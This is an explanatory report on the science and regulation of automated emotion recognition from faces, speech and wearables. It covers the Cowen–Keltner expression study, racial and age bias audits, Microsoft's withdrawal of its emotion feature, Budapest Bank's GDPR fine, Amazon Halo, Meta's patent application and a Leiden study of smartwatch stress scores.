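
The way researchers collect labels can also make facial expressions seem less ambiguous than they are. In many experiments, participants choose from a short list of emotion words, and most pick "anger" for a scowl. Barrett and colleagues report that when other options are available, people readily call the same scowl "determined" or "puzzled". Choosing from a list can even produce agreement about invented emotions with made-up expressions. Annotators who label training data often work from a list too, so high agreement between them may come partly from the list.

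Their standards can also shift with what they have just seen. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, people labeled faces ranging from neutral to scowling as "calm" or "upset". Those who saw more scowls began to require a stronger scowl before choosing "upset". An annotator who has spent the morning on angry faces might therefore label a mild scowl differently from one who has not.

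### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) examines whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations. Alan Cowen was then a visiting researcher at Google, and the project used Google's software to analyse six million public videos from 144 countries.

Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes how researchers trained a system to recognise facial expressions in videos. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips of one to three seconds and labelled the expressions with emotion words. A network learned from these labels to recognise 16 expressions, including "awe", "triumph" and "pain". Another network sorted three million videos into 653 contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting. The researchers could then measure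 how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions.

Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, report that regions of the world shared 70% of the associations between facial expressions and contexts. For instance, "awe" was more common in videos with fireworks, and "amusement" in videos of practical jokes. To compare two regions, they correlated one region's whole set of associations with the other's. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

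The context network's input included people's faces. If the network used smiles to identify weddings, the link between smiles and weddings would be partly circular. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, taking contexts only from titles and descriptions. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

This is good evidence that some facial behaviour follows situations in much the same way across the world, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its expressions from scratch. But the 70% measures how similar the regions' patterns are, not how often people make a given face. If an awed face appeared in 3% of firework videos and 1% of other videos in every region, all regions would share the association perfectly, even though 97% of firework videos would contain no awed face. Barrett's low figures and Cowen and Keltner's high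 one can therefore both be correct.

The researchers also had no record of what anyone in the videos felt. Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

Barrett criticized the labels because the raters all came from one country and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The network then applied their interpretations to everybody else. If it labeled faces "triumph" in both Brazil and Japan, this shows that similar faces occurred in both places, but not that Brazilians and Japanese people would describe those faces as triumphant.

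### One viewer or a whole audience

In a 2024 study, Cowen and colleagues showed people short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, filmed them with a webcam and asked how they felt. The researchers collected 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos from participants mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. They then tested how well these reactions predicted the feelings each video typically evoked.

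Estimates from a recording of one person's face correlated only weakly with the average reported experience, at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging the expressions of many viewers, with a statistical correction to estimate the result for a very large audience, raised the correlations to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The Japanese figure is less certain because only 61 people took the Japanese survey.

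Better software could not have closed most of this gap, because viewers reacted very differently to the same video. One American's reaction accounted for only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American expression. The highest correlation a single recording could reach was therefore 0.38, the square root of 0.145.

The design probably made the task easier than it would be in daily life. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in a pilot had reported holding back. Cowen and several of his co-authors worked at Hume AI, which built software for measuring expressions, so they had a commercial interest in the subject.

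The results support judging a group's emotions much better than judging one person's. A film studio can learn whether a scene amuses people by averaging over a few hundred viewers, without needing to read any individual viewer correctly. An employer who wants to know whether one worker is angry must rely on that worker's face alone. The study didn't test the employer's use directly, because it compared each face mainly with the feelings of other viewers of the same video.

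### Errors that differ between groups

A system that performs tolerably on average can still treat some people worse than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), the business researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, one from Microsoft and one from the Chinese company Face++. Both services gave Black players more negative emotion scores than white players.

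Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players who smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as smiles widened.

Nobody knew what the players felt, so the audit can't show which individual scores were wrong. Players with equal smiles might also have differed in other ways, such as in brow position. Still, a gap between groups that smiled equally is a serious warning for any company that planned to use such scores on job applicants or customers.

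Training labels are one likely source of the problem, because a network that learns from biased raters will reproduce their bias. In a Scientific American interview about Cowen and Keltner's work, information scientist Casey Fiesler pointed to a large body of research on implicit bias in how people judge expressions on faces of different races.

An ordinary fairness test may not reveal this. Cowen and Prasad report that their network performed consistently across demographic groups on an existing set of images with similar expression labels. This means its ratings matched the human labels about equally well for each group. If the people who labelled the images had seen more anger in Black faces, a network with the same bias would still have passed the test.

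In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to separate facial movement from appearance. They asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and to rate each expression in their own language. Because many different faces made roughly the same movement, the researchers could train their network to predict the movement's meaning while ignoring what the person looked like. This training method directly addresses one cause of racial bias. However, the ratings measure what an expression means to people who see it, not what the person in the original photograph felt.

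Cultural differences also cause errors. Cowen and colleagues found that many expressions, including those of joy and disgust, were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe. A model trained in one country predicted feelings less well in another. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country. A product could do the same, but it would need a way to select the right country's scale for each user, and a Japanese person who has lived in Toronto for 20 years might not fit either country's scale.

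Rescaling can't help when the same face means different things in different cultures. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, which a standard system would label "fear", as a threat to attack.

Accuracy also varies with age. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems on pictures of young, middle-aged and older adults. All four were most accurate for the young adults and least accurate for the older ones.

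The assumption that feelings move the face in a standard way fails for some disabled people. Parkinson's disease can make a face nearly still, and facial paralysis can prevent a smile on one side. Barrett and colleagues add that even among healthy people, facial muscles vary in size and arrangement, and some people lack certain muscles. A system that scores "engagement" from facial movement would rate a person with Parkinson's as bored every day. Averaging over time wouldn't correct the error, because it always goes in the same direction.

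Vision-language models, which take images and answer in ordinary words, make these biases harder to measure. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* notes that such models can describe expressions without a fixed list of labels and can explain their answers. An auditor then has no "anger" score to compare between groups. The auditor could instead alter only the skin colour in a photograph, ask the same question many times about each version, and count how often words such as "angry" or "hostile" appear. The background and clothing would have to stay the same, since the model can use those too.

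### What Microsoft withdrew and what it kept

Microsoft launched its emotion recognition service in 2016, according to Prégent. Software developers could send it a picture of a face and receive a confidence score for each of eight states: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. Barrett and colleagues quote the company's website as describing these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

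In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature for inferring emotions from facial expressions. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, gave three reasons: scientists had not agreed on a definition of emotions, inferences from faces did not generalize reliably across uses, regions and groups of people, and this kind of analysis increased privacy concerns. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until the end of June 2023 to stop using it.

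The first two reasons closely match Barrett and colleagues' objections. The third would still apply if the science improved, because a more accurate system would reveal more about people who never agreed to share their feelings.

Microsoft kept the parts of the service that locate a face, mark its key points, measure the angle of the head and check whether the picture is blurred or something covers the face. It also kept face recognition, which identifies people or verifies who they are, but began requiring customers to apply for access and state their purpose.

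Microsoft also retired estimates of age and gender, along with labels for smiles, hair and make-up. Most of these attributes are visible to a camera, but the company was concerned that customers could use them to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft let Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind and partially sighted people, continue to use the retired functions for accessibility. The exception has a good rationale, because a sighted person can already see a friend's smile. But the friend is a bystander, and using the inference for accessibility doesn't make it more accurate. Saying "She is smiling" would give the user the useful information without guessing how the friend feels.

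Withdrawing a dedicated feature also has limited effect when general-purpose models can do the same thing. The demonstration in which ChatGPT inferred a researcher's mood from his smile came less than two years after Microsoft's announcement.

### What Affectiva sells in 2026

Affectiva, which Picard co-founded as a spin-out from MIT, stayed in the business. Smart Eye, a Swedish company known for eye tracking, bought it in 2021. For the CES technology show in January 2026, Smart Eye prepared a demonstration that analysed visitors' faces in real time.

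The demonstration displayed eight measures. Four of them, "brow furrow", "brow raise", "mouth open" and "downturned mouth", describe what a face is doing, which anyone looking at the screen could check. The other four, "joy", "disgust", "valence" and "engagement", are interpretations of the expression. For example, a visitor who furrowed her brow to read small print might reasonably dispute a low valence score.

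The full product has more than 20 classifiers of facial expressions, and it reports nine emotional states and measures of engagement, valence and attention. Smart Eye sells it for market research and, through its subsidiary iMotions, for behavioural research. It also promotes the technology to carmakers as a way to tell whether a driver is angry or passengers are enjoying the ride.

*Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites an independent validation study in which AFFDEX, an earlier version of Affectiva's software, classified valence correctly for 73% of pictures of prototypical expressions but only 55% of moving expressions on video. Smart Eye's current networks may well do better, and the company describes its measures of engagement, valence and attention as validated. A buyer should still ask whether the validation used annotators'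 labels or people's own reports, and whether it tested single faces or averages. Market researchers can average over an audience, but a carmaker that wants to respond to an angry driver needs an accurate reading of that driver.

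## Emotion from the voice: a Hungarian bank, Amazon's Halo band and all-day recorders

A company can't see a caller's face over the phone, so it has to judge from the voice whether the caller is angry. Software can use the caller's words or the way the caller says them, and recent tests suggest that some systems rely on the words more than the phrase "tone of voice" implies.

### Pitch, loudness, rhythm and spectrum

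Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds open and close, roughly 120 times a second for a typical man and 210 for a typical woman. Loudness is the energy of the sound reaching the microphone, so it also depends on how far away the speaker is. Rhythm covers how fast someone talks and how long they pause. The spectrum is how the sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. A shout has relatively more high-frequency energy than a murmur, so software can often tell them apart even if someone has turned the recording down.

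*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how these properties vary with emotion in Chinese, German and English recordings, mostly of acted speech. In German and English, average pitch was highest for anger and lowest for sadness, although the English differences could be due to chance. In Chinese, it was highest for happiness and lowest for neutral speech. Chinese speakers talked more slowly when sad, while emotion had no significant effect on speed in the other two languages.

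Emotion explained only about 8% of the variation in average pitch across all the recordings, while the speaker's sex and language explained most of the rest. Because a single pitch reading depends more on who is talking than on how they feel, some products first record a sample of their owner's normal voice for comparison.

Most current systems use learned embeddings instead of hand-picked measurements. Developers start with a large neural network already trained on many thousands of hours of speech for another task, such as transcribing it or filling in hidden stretches of sound. This network turns each short piece of a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller network learns to predict emotion from these lists.

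Researchers at Apple compared the two approaches. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of small network on different inputs and measured its concordance with listeners' ratings of podcast clips:

| Input | Activation (arousal) | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and spectrum | 0.62 | 0.39 |
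| Embeddings from WavLM, trained to fill in hidden speech | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Embeddings from Whisper, trained to transcribe speech | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Pitch and spectrum were almost as good as embeddings for judging how activated a speaker sounded, but much worse for judging whether the speaker sounded pleased (valence). This is probably because embeddings also contain information about the words, as Geng and colleagues point out. "We won!" and "Get out!" can be equally loud and high-pitched, but the words distinguish them. Embeddings also worked better in noise. When Mitra and colleagues added loud background noise, concordance for valence was 0.14 with pitch and spectrum and 0.69 with Whisper embeddings.

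### Accuracy on natural speech

Most researchers now test their software on MSP-Podcast, a large collection of short clips from English-language podcasts. At least five listeners label the emotion in each clip, so the software's scores measure how well it agrees with listeners. The study of monologues described earlier found that agreement with the speakers' own ratings can be far lower.

In 2025 the speech conference Interspeech ran a competition on this collection with 166 entries. The software had to choose among eight emotions, and the test contained equal numbers of each. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) combined five models by majority vote. Two used only sound, two used only a transcript and one used both. The system came fourth. After the team finished training one of the models, the system reached an average F1 score of 0.44, higher than any published result from the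 competition. The organisers' baseline scored 0.33.

In the team's own validation tests, the F1 score was 0.63 for happiness, 0.56 for sadness and 0.51 for anger, but only 0.26 for fear and 0.23 for contempt. Neutral clips were almost 26 times as common as fearful ones in the training data, so the models had few examples of fear to learn from. A general-purpose language model, given only the transcripts and no training on the task, identified fear better than either sound-only model or the whole combination.

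The competition excluded clips that the listeners could not agree on. A company can't exclude such calls, so in that respect the task was easier than real use.

Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) found similar accuracy in *Audio System One Model*, which tested many systems on 3,113 podcast clips, again with eight emotions. The two best systems, which both used a transcript as well as the sound, scored 0.40. The clips were different from those in the competition, so the lower score doesn't mean accuracy had fallen.

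Bellver-Soler and colleagues also tested six audio language models, which accept a recording and answer questions about it in words. The best, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 0.31 without special training. Given only a transcript, it scored 0.26, or 84% of that score. On 17 other collections, mostly of actors reading sentences that gave no clue to the emotion, the best audio language model averaged only 0.28, against 0.42 for the researchers' own system. They conclude that the language models "mostly read", relying more on the words than on how they are spoken.

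These were fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger commercial ones may make better use of sound. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) played emotionally neutral sentences in four speaking styles to OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. With no clues from the wording, the models recognised the style between 65% and 73% of the time. But the voices were synthetic, and synthetic anger may be more obvious than a real customer's annoyance.

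### Language, accent and sex

Geng and colleagues trained models to recognize four emotions in one language and tested them on another. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also asked six Chinese and six German speakers to label some of the recordings. Neither group knew the other's language.

| | Chinese recordings | German recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% |
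| Model trained on German | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |

The models beat native listeners in the language they were trained on and did worse than foreign listeners in the other one. But the 98.9% is heavily inflated, because all the German recordings came from a single actor and the model was tested on the same voice it had learned from. When it was tested on Chinese, both the speakers and the language were new, so the results can't separate the two effects. The English recordings came from improvised conversations and were harder for models and listeners alike. No model scored above 68% on them, even when its training data included English.

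Spontaneous speech gives a better idea of how a product would perform abroad. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained a model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and then adapted it to Taiwanese Mandarin. After ten hours of Mandarin, its concordance for arousal was 0.55, about the same as that of a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. It needed 20 hours to match that model on valence, and its concordance was still only 0.27. The Mandarin-trained model did no better, so a company that added more local data might still judge valence poorly. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the underlying network, WavLM, had learned mostly from English.

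Accuracy often differs between men and women, but the direction varies. In a set of Apple's own recordings, Mitra and colleagues found that balanced accuracy exceeded 75% for 7% of the women and about 14% of the men. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that the two commercial models recognised speaking style 5 to 6 percentage points better in female voices. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work that also found higher scores for women.

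The training method alone can reverse the gap between the sexes. In tests on Urdu speech in *Learning More with Less* (2025), the original model was right for 74% of female and 54% of male speakers. After an extra stage of training meant to improve accuracy, the figures were 41% and 73%. Overall accuracy rose by 10% even though accuracy for women fell, because 86% of the dataset was male. *EMO-Debias* (2025) found that accuracy fell and the gap grew as the ratio of one sex to the other in the training data increased, up to 40 to 1.

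There is less direct evidence on accents. The commercial models that Shamsaie and Modarressi tested answered questions about a spoken sentence less accurately when the voice had a Mandarin accent than when it had a General American one (88.1% against 93.8% for OpenAI's model). The test measured comprehension, but misunderstood words could also affect emotion inference in any system that relies on them. Shamsaie and Modarressi also cite an older audit in which five commercial transcription services got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

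Dialect can also make labels unreliable, since listeners from outside a community may hear anger where its members don't. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion software on tweets in African American Vernacular English. To address this problem, it had African American annotators fluent in the dialect judge the tweets that used it most. A fair test of voice software would need labels from listeners who share the speakers' community and dialect.

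Differences between individuals are larger than any of these group gaps. On podcast clips, Mitra and colleagues' best system had an overall balanced accuracy of 68% across six emotions, but its accuracy was above 50% for only 39% of speakers and above 75% for only about 5%. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since each speaker contributed few clips. Even so, a good average score gives buyers little assurance that a product will work on their own voice.

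### What Budapest Bank's software did

Budapest Bank inferred its customers' emotions for more than three years before the Hungarian data protection authority stopped it. The authority made its decision on 8 February 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, posted an English summary on its website that May.

The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the bank recorded all customer service calls and used software each night to search the new recordings for keywords and estimate each caller's emotional state. *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the software measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech.

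The software then produced a list of customers, ranked by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees chose people from the list, and customer service rang them to ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It argued that the system held no identifying data, but each call had a number that staff could link to a customer.

The bank had not told customers that software was judging their emotions, though a customer might well welcome a call to put something right. Its privacy notice listed only quality assurance and complaint prevention. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said a fuller notice would have made the introduction to each call too long.

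The software also scored employees, and the bank used the results to rate its call handlers' work. These employees had even less choice than the customers about being on the phone.

### Why legitimate interest failed

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking for consent if it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and has done a balancing test to check that people's rights don't outweigh that interest.

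Budapest Bank relied on its interest in keeping customers and making its operations more efficient. The authority rejected this claim because of how the bank had weighed its interests against people's rights. It did not hold that analysing calls with AI is always unlawful.

First, the bank had treated several purposes as one. Calling an unhappy customer and rating an employee affect different people in different ways, so each needs its own justification. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* notes that neither the privacy notice nor the balancing test separated the purposes.

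The bank also had no working safeguards to offset the risk to customers. Its own impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of data, had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk, and listed informing customers and giving them a right to object as remedies. In practice, customers were told nothing about the analysis and had no technical means of objecting, and the authority found that the bank had known this when it planned the system. Since one aim was to keep customers, the authority also classed the analysis as marketing, which people have an absolute right to refuse.

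DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority also criticised the software for predicting customers' emotions poorly. This weakened the bank's case, because a company can hardly claim to need an intrusive analysis that doesn't achieve its purpose. A more accurate system would have answered this criticism but would still have left customers uninformed. The authority considered that such software could be justified only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as treating some patients.

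A more contentious finding was that the ranking counted as automated decision-making, even though employees chose whom to call, because the ranking influenced their choice. Lewis Silkin doubts this reading, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The outcome didn't depend on this finding, and the authority's summary doesn't list Article 22 among the infringed provisions.

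The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue its other processing only if it complied with the GDPR. It also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 to €700,000 in published conversions). A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The fine was still Hungary's largest under the GDPR in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026).

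CMS reads the decision as a hint that only informed and freely given consent could support this kind of analysis. A bank could in principle ask for it at the start of a call, with another line for people who refuse. (The EU has since added rules specific to emotion recognition, which a later section covers.)

### Amazon's Halo band

Amazon's Halo, a screenless wristband announced in August 2020, had an optional feature called Tone that analysed the wearer's voice. According to SlashGear's *Amazon Halo fitness band has microphones to track your voice tone*, the band contained a motion sensor, a thermometer, a heart-rate monitor and two microphones, with a button to turn the microphones off.

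To switch Tone on, wearers recorded a sample of their speech, which Amazon used to make a personal voice profile. The band then captured short samples of speech through the day. Software compared their pitch, intensity, tempo and rhythm with the profile and rated the wearer's voice for "positivity" and "energy", which are close to valence and arousal. ACS's *Amazon can now track your emotions* explains positivity as how happy or sad the wearer sounded and energy as how excited or tired.

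If Tone depended mainly on the properties Amazon listed, its energy rating was probably the more reliable of the two. In Mitra and colleagues' comparison, pitch and spectrum worked well for activation and poorly for valence. The enrolment recording would have helped account for differences in people's natural pitch, but it couldn't show whether someone raising their voice was delighted or furious.

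Amazon said Tone would help wearers "better understand how they may sound to others", which listeners' labels can support. But its own example also made a claim about how wearers feel. It said a difficult work call might be followed by less positivity in talking to family, and called this an indication of the impact of stress on emotional wellbeing. A voice could also sound flat because the speaker has a sore throat or doesn't want to wake a baby.

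The processing was more private than the bank's. Science Focus' *Amazon's new fitness tracker will be able to analyse your emotions* reports Amazon's statement that the wearer's phone analysed the speech samples and then deleted them, so that nobody, "not even the customer", ever heard them. Tech Monitor adds that customers could download or delete their data from the app. But because the recordings were deleted, a wearer who saw a low score for a conversation couldn't play it back to check whether they had really sounded unhappy.

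Within a week of Halo's announcement, the privacy group EPIC criticised its "opaque, unproven algorithms" and its collection of biometric data in *Amazon Claims 'Halo' Device Will Monitor User's Voice for 'Emotional Well-Being'* (2020). Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited Amazon with thinking through how to protect users' data in its buyer's guide *Amazon Halo*, but noted that the company hadn't addressed how it could use inferences. Deleting a recording doesn't limit how the score made from it can be used. Fortune (2020) listed the insurer John Hancock among Halo's partners. It did not report that the insurer would receive tone scores, but a customer would want a clear rule against it.

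Amazon left the microphones out of its next band, the Halo View, in 2021. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) attributes this to the public backlash. Mozilla's *Amazon Halo View* (2022) notes that the app could still run the analysis through the phone's microphone. Amazon then closed the whole line, and from 1 August 2023 neither the devices nor the app worked, according to MyHealthyApple's *Amazon Halo Tone Analysis*. Since the sleep and fitness functions ended too, the closure is weak evidence that customers rejected voice analysis in particular.

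### Meta's patent application

Meta has applied to patent a much broader system, a wearable that would infer its user's mood through the day. It filed the application on 16 December 2025, and the US patent office published it on 2 July 2026. The Next Web describes the patent as granted, but eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) treats it as pending. The publication date supports eWeek, because 2 July was a Thursday, when the office publishes applications, and it issues granted patents on Tuesdays.

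The device described in Meta's patent would record and transcribe speech. A machine-learning model would then estimate the user's emotions from their words, tone, pace, pauses and breathing, and from sounds such as sighs and laughter. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* quotes a passage that links these sounds to "time of day, location, user activity, or digital interaction". The system would add each estimate to a lasting record of the user's moods.

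Meta presents this as a fitness coach. The device could suggest a routine, choose a moment when the user seems ready to exercise, or correct their posture. It could also compare moods with medication times and report that the user seems happier at a certain hour or after a dose.

Such a report could easily mislead. Suppose a man takes an antidepressant at eight each morning, at breakfast with his children, and spends the rest of the day alone. He will probably laugh more around eight than at noon. In the log, the tablet would be associated with happiness even if it had no effect, because he always takes it at the same hour and with his children. To separate these influences, he would have to vary when he takes the medicine, which patients shouldn't do just to improve a fitness tracker's data.

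Context can make an emotion estimate more accurate, but in Meta's design it also makes the record more revealing. A stranger could learn little from a mood score of 0.3 alone, but could infer an illness if the score were attached to a clinic's address and a medication time.

Meta told 404 Media that its patents often disclose concepts that "may or may not be implemented". Companies do patent many ideas they never build, and the application is not evidence that the system works. The Next Web argues that the detail about medication suggests more than speculation, but applicants have good reason to describe every variation they can think of, because this can widen their protection.

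Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected for a different reason. He told reporters that Meta wanted to profit from advertisements aimed at people's emotional vulnerabilities. The application describes coaching, so his claim about advertising is a prediction. However, advertisers wouldn't need very accurate estimates. If sad people bought slightly more of a product, targeting them could be profitable across millions of users even if many individual estimates were wrong.

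### Recorders already on sale

People can already buy devices that would supply much of the same data. Friend, a pendant sold in the United States since 2025, listens to its wearer's surroundings and sends comments to their phone. In 2025, Amazon bought Bee, which makes a recording wristband, and that December Meta bought Limitless, which makes a recording pendant. These products were designed mainly for companionship or for keeping notes and summaries of conversations, not for scoring moods.

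A pendant that deletes the audio but stores the transcript still keeps most of what a model like Qwen2.5-Omni-7B uses to infer emotion. Its owner could ask a chatbot a year later how a colleague had felt in a meeting.

Camera glasses have sold in much larger numbers; The Next Web puts Meta's sales at seven million pairs. It reports that two US lawsuits accuse Meta of misleading customers about how it handled their footage, and that data workers in Kenya lost their jobs after revealing that they had reviewed intimate footage from the glasses. The report doesn't link their work to emotion inference, but it shows how private recordings can reach strangers.

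Emotion inference could create a similar need for human reviewers. Podcasts may be a poor guide to how people sound at home, and if a developer collected home recordings to improve a model that learns from observers' labels, someone would have to listen to them. Halo avoided this in everyday use by deleting each sample on the phone, so Amazon could not have used those samples to correct Tone's mistakes.

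### The people who didn't buy the device

A wearer can agree to the recording of their own voice by accepting the device's privacy policy, but they have no authority to consent for anyone else in the conversation.

Suppose a woman wears a recording pendant to dinner with her sister, who mentions an upcoming operation. The sister may not notice the pendant or know what it does. If she does notice it, she can ask the wearer to take it off, which may be awkward, or say less than she wanted to. Only the wearer has an account with the company, so only she can open the app the next day to see what it stored or withdraw her agreement.

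A bank can ask for consent more easily than someone wearing a recorder can. It can start every call with a recorded message that explains the analysis and offers a choice. Budapest Bank thought such a message would be too long, but it could have played one. Someone who wears a recorder into a café would have to explain it to each person within earshot. A light on the device can show that it is recording, but not that software will estimate how people feel. If people keep talking near the light, that is weak evidence that they agree to the analysis.

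Enrolling the owner's voice would help a good deal if the device discarded all other voices at once, before sending anything elsewhere. It would still have to capture and analyse a stranger's voice for a moment to establish that it isn't the owner's. It would also make mistakes, most often with people who sound like the owner, who may include the sister.

Even if a device could perfectly separate the wearer's voice from other people's, the wearer's words would often reveal what the other person said. If a wearer says to her sister, "I'm so sorry, when is the operation?", the transcript contains her sister's medical news even though it includes none of her sister's speech.

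## Stress and mood from watches and phones

The pulse sensor in a watch measures only its wearer, whereas a recording pendant picks up everyone nearby. About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, and many watches show a stress score. Phones record less about the body than watches do but much more about behaviour, such as where their owners go and when they sleep.

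### How a pulse becomes a stress score

A watch detects the pulse much as a camera pointed at a face does, but it shines its own light into the wrist and measures how much comes back. Software then records the time of each pulse.

Software that scores stress treats a fast pulse with low heart-rate variability as a sign of stress. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. The parasympathetic nervous system slows the heart and can adjust its rate from one beat to the next, for instance with each breath. When the body prepares for effort, this influence weakens and the sympathetic nervous system speeds the heart up, so the beats come faster and more evenly.

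A standard measure of variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For *n* intervals, *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, the formula is:

RMSSD = √( [(*I*₂ − *I*₁)² + (*I*₃ − *I*₂)² + … + (*I*ₙ − *I*ₙ₋₁)²] ÷ (*n* − 1) )

Suppose a watch measures intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds. The successive differences are 20, −30 and 20. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which average about 567, and the square root of 567 is about 24 milliseconds.

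Because RMSSD depends on such small differences, it is sensitive to timing errors. If the wearer moves her arm and the software marks the pulse between the second and third intervals 40 milliseconds late, the intervals become 800, 860, 750 and 810. Her average heart rate is still about 75 beats a minute, but her RMSSD jumps from 24 to 80, so a watch that measures heart rate well can still measure variability badly.

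Large errors do occur in daily life. the5krunner's *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (2026), a running-technology blog post, describes a study in which people wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and an electrocardiogram, the medical standard, for a whole day. The two agreed fairly well when people were sitting, lying down or asleep, but much less well when they walked, stood or changed posture. For some people, the watch's RMSSD was wrong by more than 100 milliseconds. It was too high for some and too low for others, so no single correction would fix it.

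Most wearers see only a score derived from these measurements. Garmin's Vivosmart 4 combines heart rate, heart rate variability and movement into a number from 0 to 100 every three minutes. Garmin counts scores up to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. The algorithm comes from Firstbeat, whose published description is too vague for others to reproduce it, according to Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. Companies can also change their algorithms in a software update. As the5krunner points out, a trend over several months may reflect the update rather than a change in the wearer's body.

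### The Leiden study

In 2025, Siepe and colleagues tested whether the watch's scores match what people feel. They used data from a Leiden University project that aimed to build an early-warning system for depression in students. The students wore a Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and received four short surveys a day on their phones. They rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they also rated "Last night, I slept well".

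For stress and tiredness, the researchers averaged the watch's readings from 15 minutes before each survey to 15 minutes after it. They then compared students with themselves, asking whether a student who felt more stressed than usual also had a higher score than usual. For tiredness they used Garmin's "body battery", an estimate of the wearer's energy from 0 to 100, and for sleep they used the number of hours the watch had recorded. They left out anyone with less than a quarter of the possible data, so the number of students differs between the three results:

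| Feeling | Students | Watch measure | Change for each extra point of self-report | Standardised association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 730 | Stress score | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | 781 | Body battery | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | 709 | Hours asleep | 0.33 hours (20 minutes) longer | 0.26 |

The standardised association, which can be read much like a correlation, was close to zero for stress. A student who went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would on average have a score only three points higher out of 100. Time of day made a much bigger difference, with midday scores about 19 points higher than morning ones. In a model without time of day, self-reported stress accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the scores. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, called the correlation "basically zero", Android Authority reports.

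The results for tiredness were slightly better. Body battery was about nine points lower at the tired end of the scale than at the other end, but the model's predictions were still typically off by about 20 points. The results were best for sleep, perhaps because a watch can detect hours of stillness fairly directly and people who sleep longer usually feel they slept better.

The finding on stress doesn't depend much on how the researchers matched the two kinds of data. They tried windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each survey, and the change in the score ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points. Age, gender and depressive symptoms made no significant difference, though the project had excluded people with more than mild depression at the start.

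Both the watch's stress scores and the students' survey answers had weaknesses. More than half of the scores fell between 0 and 25, with a sharp break at 25, the highest value that still counts as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the software holds scores down to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. This may make the watch more pleasant to own, but it would discard information. The surveys measured stress with a single question, and about a third went unanswered. The average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, so even a good sensor would have had few very stressful moments to detect.

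### An old watch, or a different kind of stress?

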